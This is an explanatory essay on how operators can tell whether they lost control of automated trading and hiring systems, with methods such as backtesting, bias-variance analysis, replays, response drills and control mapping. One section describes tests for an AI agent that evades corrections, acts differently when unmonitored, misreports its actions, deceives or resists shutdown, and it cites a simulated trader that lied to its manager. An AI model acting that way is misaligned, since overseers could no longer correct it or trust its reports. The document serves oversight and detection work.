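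A backtest also assumes that days are independent, but bad days in markets tend to come together, so ten exceptions in one turbulent month are weaker evidence than 0.03 per cent suggests. It counts each exception once, whatever the size of the loss, so a bank that lost $460 million in a morning, as Knight Capital did, could stay in the green zone.

The Committee also points out that trading during the day can cause an exception without any fault in the risk model, because the model considers only the positions held at the end of a day. Banks therefore count exceptions twice, once with their actual results and once with the results they would have had if those positions had stayed the same, and use the higher count. A runaway program that buys and sells within the day would show up mainly in the actual results, so a gap between the two counts is a reason to examine the trading programs.

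In hiring, auditors have used limits of this kind, such as Rhea and colleagues' minimum rank correlation of 0.90. An employer could set one for wrong rejections by deciding how many suitable people it will tolerate finding in a random sample of 100 rejected applicants. Limits in either field can become outdated, as Citigroup's threshold for price moves did.

### What US bank supervisors mean by model risk

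A letter known as SR 11-7 was the main US guidance on such checks for 15 years. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026. Two other bank regulators issued the same text, which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance defines *model risk* as "the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models", including consequences of decisions based on a model's output. This is broader than model error, because a bank can also lose money by using an accurate model for the wrong purpose. The guidance recommends that banks compare a model's outputs with real outcomes and consider adjusting or rebuilding the model if it persistently breaches the bank's own thresholds. It recommends the same for vendors' models, even if the vendor does not share its code. Banks should also assess the combined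 risk of models that interact or rely on the same data.

But the guidance leaves out much of the software that causes trouble in trading. It covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates, and excludes simple rule-based software. Knight's order router would probably fall outside it, and so might an execution algorithm that just sells 9 per cent of recent volume. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. It is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

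In November 2026 one of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), partly filled this gap with a framework for its examiners. The OCC (2026) calls the technology "super intelligence" and covers market activities among other uses. The framework creates no new requirements, according to a law firm's summary, Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). But the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or a vendor can change it, so a bank may need to test such a system repeatedly.

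### Repeating the run and splitting the error

If a tool gives a wrong answer, the operator can run the same case again many times. The errors may all point the same way or scatter around the right answer. With a known right answer, the average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is the gap between a tool's average answer and the right one. *Variance* is the average squared distance between each answer and the tool's average. Suppose experienced recruiters agree that an applicant deserves a score of 75, and two tools each score the resume five times.

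| | Scores | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 68, 74, 71, 70, 72 | 71 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Tool B | 82, 68, 76, 74, 75 | 75 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The tools have the same error but need different remedies. Averaging several runs would remove most of tool B's error but not tool A's. To fix tool A, someone has to find out what it misreads or undervalues.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this split to study how language models fail. They gave exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety to models from 2025, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The share of the error that came from variance rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

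Harder questions also take longer, which could explain the pattern. The researchers therefore split each question's answers into a longer and a shorter half. The longer answers were still less consistent, although about as accurate on average. In one family of models, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose with model size, but this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment with one model, averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged.

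Hägele and colleagues did not test trading or hiring. If the pattern holds there, an agent that takes dozens of steps before it places an order may not repeat its mistake when an investigator reruns it once. Averaging is also less useful for an agent than for a resume scorer because, as the researchers note, actions in the world often can't be undone. A trading firm would have to average the agent's proposed orders before executing any of them.

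In hiring, Roy and colleagues repeated each judgment 20 times, which is enough to measure variance. Bias is harder to measure because a resume has no official correct score. Trading firms can rerun a program on recorded data, but they too need an independent standard for what it should have done. If they use the program's settings as the standard, a program that follows bad settings perfectly will show no error.

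A large share of variance in a model's errors can also be falsely reassuring. Hägele and colleagues compare variance to industrial accidents and bias to the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. A blog post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that a model's errors can be almost all variance because it makes very few of them. Such a model could still pursue a harmful goal effectively. A broken model that always gives the same answer has no variance, but it has no goal either. A reply under the post, apparently from the researchers, concedes that their word "incoherence" caused confusion and that they had measured only how consistent errors are between runs.

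The objection is sound, and it applies to much simpler tools. A parser that always drops dates from two-column resumes because it can't read them produces pure bias without pursuing any goal. Variance also has several possible causes, and another post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that they need different remedies. Separating bias from variance therefore helps an operator choose a remedy but can't establish whether the operator still has control.

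### Replaying the event with one component removed

A replay helps distinguish a fault in one system from a failure caused by systems interacting. The investigator rebuilds the event from logs in a simulator and checks that the simulation reproduces what happened. The investigator then removes one component at a time and runs the event again. The losses below, in millions of dollars, are invented for two cases, each with two trading programs.

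| Programs running | One program at fault | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 100 |
| A only | 95 | 10 |
| B only | 5 | 10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The loss that arises only when the programs run together is

joint loss = both − A only − B only + neither.

In the first case it is 100 − 95 − 5 + 0 = 0, and program A does nearly all the damage by itself. In the second it is 100 − 10 − 10 + 0 = 80. In that case, removing either program would prevent most of the loss, so an investigator who removes only A will wrongly conclude that A was to blame.

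A large joint loss doesn't prove that both programs followed their specifications, because a defective program may cause harm only when it runs with another. The investigator should therefore also replace each program with a corrected version. If the corrected version prevents the loss, the defect contributed to it. If neither program needs correcting and the loss still occurs, it is an interaction failure. Barrett and colleagues recommend looking beyond defective components for this reason.

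Researchers have used similar methods in simulated markets. Tran and Yu, for example, copied a market partway through a run and changed one program's behaviour. Real markets are much harder to replay because the investigator would need other firms' programs, or stand-ins that react as those programs would have. Playing back the recorded prices isn't enough, because those prices include the effect of the orders under investigation. If a replay removes a sale of 75,000 contracts but keeps the price fall it helped cause, the other programs will react to a fall that might not have happened without the sale.

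Replays are simpler in hiring, since an employer can put the same resumes through an older parser and leave everything else unchanged. But the employer needs access to the old version, which a vendor may have withdrawn. If the tool can give the same resume different scores on different runs, the employer also has to run each version many times. Otherwise, the employer may mistake ordinary variation for the effect of the parser.

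### Comparing the speed of harm with the speed of the response

To compare the time available with the time it takes to detect, decide and stop, an operator first has to say how much harm is serious. Then

time available = serious loss / loss per minute.

At Knight's average rate of $10.2 million a minute, a firm that considers $50 million serious has about 4.9 minutes.

The firm also needs realistic response times, which it can measure in unannounced drills. Suppose ten drills take 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 9, 14 and 23 minutes from the start of the fault to the last order. If the firm has 10 minutes to stop trading, the average of 8 minutes is within the limit, but two of the ten drills exceed it. The slow cases matter most, because they may well be the ones in which nobody understands the fault.

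The regulators' accounts of Knight and Citigroup include enough times to make this comparison afterwards. Regular drills that measure all three delays appear to be more a proposal than an established practice, particularly in hiring. An employer could run one by adding a few resumes with known scores to a batch and recording how long staff take to notice that some have the wrong result. Steptoe reports that OCC examiners may consider whether staff have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. A timed drill would be better evidence of this than a written procedure.

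The result depends heavily on when an error counts as detected. If a warning on a screen is enough, Citigroup detected its error before the sale began, more than ten minutes before anyone there noticed it. For this test, an error should count as detected when someone able to act understands that the firm's own system is causing harm.

Drills also tend to make firms look faster than they are, because staff who suspect a drill lose nothing by pressing the switch. Stopping a program may not end the harm if the firm is left with positions it can't sell or if other firms' programs keep selling.

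### Mapping who controls what

The time comparison can show that a response was too slow, but not why. To find the cause, an investigator can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the hazard analysis method that Barrett and colleagues apply to AI. Its four steps fit Knight's accident as follows.

1. **Name the losses and hazards.** The loss is money that Knight can't afford, and the hazard is a program that sends orders no customer wants.
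2. **Draw the control structure.** Staff control the order router, the router sends orders to exchanges, and a monitoring screen tells staff what position the firm holds.
3. **List the control actions that could be unsafe.** An action may be missing, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong length. Knight's staff did not disconnect the router, and they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked.
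4. **Explain how each could happen.** The screen showed no limits and fell behind, nobody read the warning e-mails, and the firm had no procedure for disconnecting the router.

Barrett and colleagues' approach takes its data from diagrams, permissions, procedures and interviews with the people who do the work. They demonstrate it on an imagined surveillance system at an intelligence agency, not on trading or hiring.

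Chin and colleagues offer a broader checklist. An operator must be able to set and change its goals. It also needs a working control loop, which means it can sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. Its capacity to respond has to match the disturbances it faces, an idea from cybernetics called *requisite variety*. The goals of the people and systems involved also have to be compatible. The table applies this checklist to the trading and hiring cases.

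| What control requires | A weak point in trading | A weak point in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and changing goals | A fund sells regardless of price and doesn't revise the order as the market falls | An employer can't change how a vendor's model weighs skills |
| A working control loop | Knight's screen falls behind when trading is heavy | Recruiters never see the applicants below the cut-off |
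| Capacity to respond | A Citigroup trader faces 711 warnings in one window | Three recruiters face ten thousand resumes |
| Compatible goals | A firm profits when its program learns to collude | A tool trained to imitate past hiring repeats its prejudices |

The checklist finds failures that STPA might miss if the investigator draws the diagram too narrowly, such as a control loop that works perfectly but serves a goal that should have changed hours ago. Chin and colleagues also insist on asking who has control and at what level, since one party can lose it while another keeps it. In May 2010, for example, the exchange could still stop the fall when the trading firms no longer could.

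The main risk with both methods is that they nearly always find a weakness. No firm has perfect screens, complete procedures and fully compatible goals, and an investigator who already knows the outcome will pick the weakness that fits it. A diagram may also show formal authority that nobody would use in practice, such as a junior trader's right to shut down the firm's main system. A broken link explains a loss of control only if repairing it would have let the operator act in time, which investigators can test only with a replay or a drill.

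### Looking for goal-directed deviation

Most of the failures in trading and hiring involve software that doesn't hide anything or resist anyone. A language model that can act and report on its own actions could also depart from its specification in a way that consistently serves some other goal. It would suggest this if the deviation persisted after correction, if it changed when the system appeared to be under observation, or if the system misreported it.

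To check for persistence, the operator corrects the instruction or blocks the method the system used, confirms that the correction took effect, and then sees whether the system reaches the same result another way. To check for adaptation, the operator runs similar tasks with and without visible monitoring, in random order. Suppose a trading agent exceeds its position limit in 2 of 200 sessions with visible monitoring and 12 of 200 without it. If visible monitoring made no difference, a gap at least this large in this direction would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. To check for misreporting, the operator compares the agent's report of its actions with records the agent can't edit, such as the exchange's list of trades.

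The Institute for Security and Technology has a longer list of warning signs for AI in general, including covert planning, deception, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without authorisation. It separates behaviour that would be a warning in theory from documented cases. It sets five warning levels above normal operation. The lowest covers cases found only in research, and isolated incidents in real use rank higher. Scheurer's simulated trader, which lied to its manager, is evidence from research. In hiring, Roy and colleagues found false justifications, but only when someone had deliberately manipulated the model.

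Ordinary faults can produce all three signs. A deviation may persist because someone forgot to update one server, as happened at Knight. Behaviour may differ under monitoring because the monitored tasks are easier. A model may give a false explanation without planning to deceive, because it produces a plausible reason for any answer. One sign alone is therefore weak evidence of loss of control, but if a system finds new ways around several corrections and also conceals them, a simple fault is an unlikely explanation.

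A clean result is only mildly reassuring, because a capable model may detect the test. Loss of control can also occur without any such behaviour, as the crash of May 2010 shows.

### What limits every test

A surprising result does not prove either a loss of control or a model error. Suppose a firm has a surprising loss from ordinary causes on 1 trading day in 100, and loses control on 1 day in 10,000. Over 10,000 days it will have about 100 surprising losses from ordinary causes and one from a loss of control. A manager who treats every surprising loss as a loss of control will be wrong about 99 per cent of the time. The model may not be at fault either, since a takeover bid can ruin a sensible trade. Unsurprising results do not rule out a loss of control, because two colluding programs can produce steady profits every day.

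Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Staff at Knight generally ignored messages like the 97 e-mails that now seem damning, and an investigator would need to know how many similar messages had been false alarms. One remedy is to mix the records of the bad day with those of uneventful days, remove the outcomes, and ask reviewers on which day they would have stopped trading. If they can't pick out the bad day, it is unfair to expect that staff should have. The remedy works less well for famous accidents, because reviewers will recognise them.

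Rare events limit what a clean record can show. If a kill switch fails 5 per cent of the time, the chance that it works in 60 drills in a row is

0.95^60 ≈ 4.6%.

Sixty successful drills in a row are reasonable evidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent, but not that it is below 1 per cent, because a system with a 1 per cent failure rate would pass all 60 more than half the time. Drills in calm conditions are also weak evidence of what would happen on a day when every program at the firm is busy.

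Missing logs can make an accident impossible to classify. The operator needs a record of the inputs, software version, settings, and outputs, and of when each person saw something and acted. Gaps are seldom random, because the component that failed may also be the one that should have written the record. *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, in the National Law Review, reports that the framework mentions records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions, along with procedures to suspend a system or reverse its actions. Without such records, an investigator should leave the cause open and not treat the absence of a recorded fault as evidence that the system worked.

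### A workable order

Some of the work has to come before an accident. The operator writes its limits, draws the control map and measures its response times while everything is normal. Once something goes wrong, the following order avoids most wasted effort:

1. **Compare the times and, if necessary, stop the system.** If the harm may become serious before staff can find the cause, they should stop first and investigate later. Knight's staff did the opposite. A market maker may have to reduce its positions gradually, since a sudden stop can leave it exposed.
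2. **Save the logs and check them against outside records.** If a language model wrote some of the reports, this has to happen before anyone relies on them.
3. **Compare the outcome with the written limits.** A result within them may be unlucky or unpleasant but needs no special explanation.
4. **Repeat the run.** This separates random variation from a consistent fault.
5. **Replay the event.** The operator removes or corrects one component at a time.
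6. **Return to the control map.** The operator looks for the link whose repair would have allowed a timely response.
7. **Look for goal-directed deviation.** This is worthwhile if a system can choose its own actions and the earlier steps leave its behaviour unexplained. If the outside records contradict the system's reports, the operator should do it at once.

Under the working definition, the time comparison then determines whether the operator lost control, whatever the cause. An operator that had an adequate test and time to run it, but never did, neglected to check.

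### An invented trading incident

A firm runs one program that trades shares and another that hedges the first one's positions by selling futures. The firm's written limit is a combined loss of $1 million a day, but no software enforces it. One morning at 10:00 the futures market is thin, and the hedging program's sales push prices down. The share program buys in response to the fall, and the hedging program then sells more futures.

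The firm loses $500,000 a minute from 10:00, so it reaches its $1 million limit at 10:02. An alarm sounds at 10:01, and staff spend four minutes trying to find out which program is at fault. They then stop both programs, which takes ten seconds. The response, counted from the first loss, has taken 5 minutes and 10 seconds, and the firm has lost about $2.6 million. Losses passed the limit before staff stopped the programs, so the firm lost control for a little over three minutes.

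The firm's risk model has had three exceptions in the last 250 days, including this one. The expected number is 2.5, so the backtest gives no warning, even though the loss was far above the limit. When staff run each program 30 times on the recorded data, it sends the same orders every time, and those orders match its settings, so the programs are neither erratic nor in breach of their specifications.

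The replay explains the loss. With both programs running, the simulator produces a loss of $2.5 million, close to the real one. The share program alone loses $0.2 million, the hedging program alone loses $0.3 million, and with neither there is no loss. The joint loss is

2.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0 = $2.0 million.

This was an interaction failure inside one firm. The control map shows that each program had its own limit but no shared limit covered both, and that the alarm did not identify the source of the loss. Staff find no sign of goal-directed deviation. Both programs follow fixed rules, both stopped on command, and the exchange's records match the firm's logs.

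If staff had stopped both programs as soon as the alarm sounded, their trading would have ended at 10:01:10 with a loss of about $0.6 million. An automatic block triggered by their combined loss would remove the need for staff to decide so quickly, but the firm would still have to change how the programs react to each other.

### An invented hiring incident

A hospital group receives 2,000 applications for nursing posts, and its screening tool rejects 1,800. The group holds back the rejection letters until recruiters have read a random sample of 100 rejected applications. Based on earlier vacancies, it expects about three suitable people in the sample, and it has decided to investigate if there are eight or more. If the true rate is still 3 per cent, about 1 per cent of samples would contain eight or more. The recruiters find 11, and at that rate only about one sample in 5,000 would contain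 11 or more.

The employer then scores the 11 resumes 30 times each. For one nurse, whom experienced recruiters rate at 74, the tool's average is 58 with a variance of 9. The bias is 16 points, so

error = 16² + 9 = 265.

Variance accounts for only about 3 per cent of the error, and the share is similar for most of the other resumes, so averaging more runs would not help.

The vendor had updated the parser the week before. When the employer runs the 11 resumes through the old version with the same scoring model, nine of them pass. Those nine had been rejected because the new parser drops nursing licences from two-column resumes. The other two rejections are not alarming, since the employer expected about three mistakes in the sample. The tool's written reasons list a missing licence, which is accurate for the text it received, so they are not a sign of concealment.

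The recruiters finish reading the sample on day 5, the employer decides what to do by day 7, and rescoring ends on day 8. Because the employer has corrected the tool 22 days before offers go out on day 30, the fault was a model error. If the sample is typical, the old parser restores about 160 suitable applicants out of the 1,800.

The correction may not help all of them. If 15 have accepted jobs elsewhere by day 8, the employer has lost its chance to hire them, though some would have left anyway. An employer that competes for scarce nurses should therefore count from the day good applicants start taking other jobs, which may be weeks before it makes its own offers.
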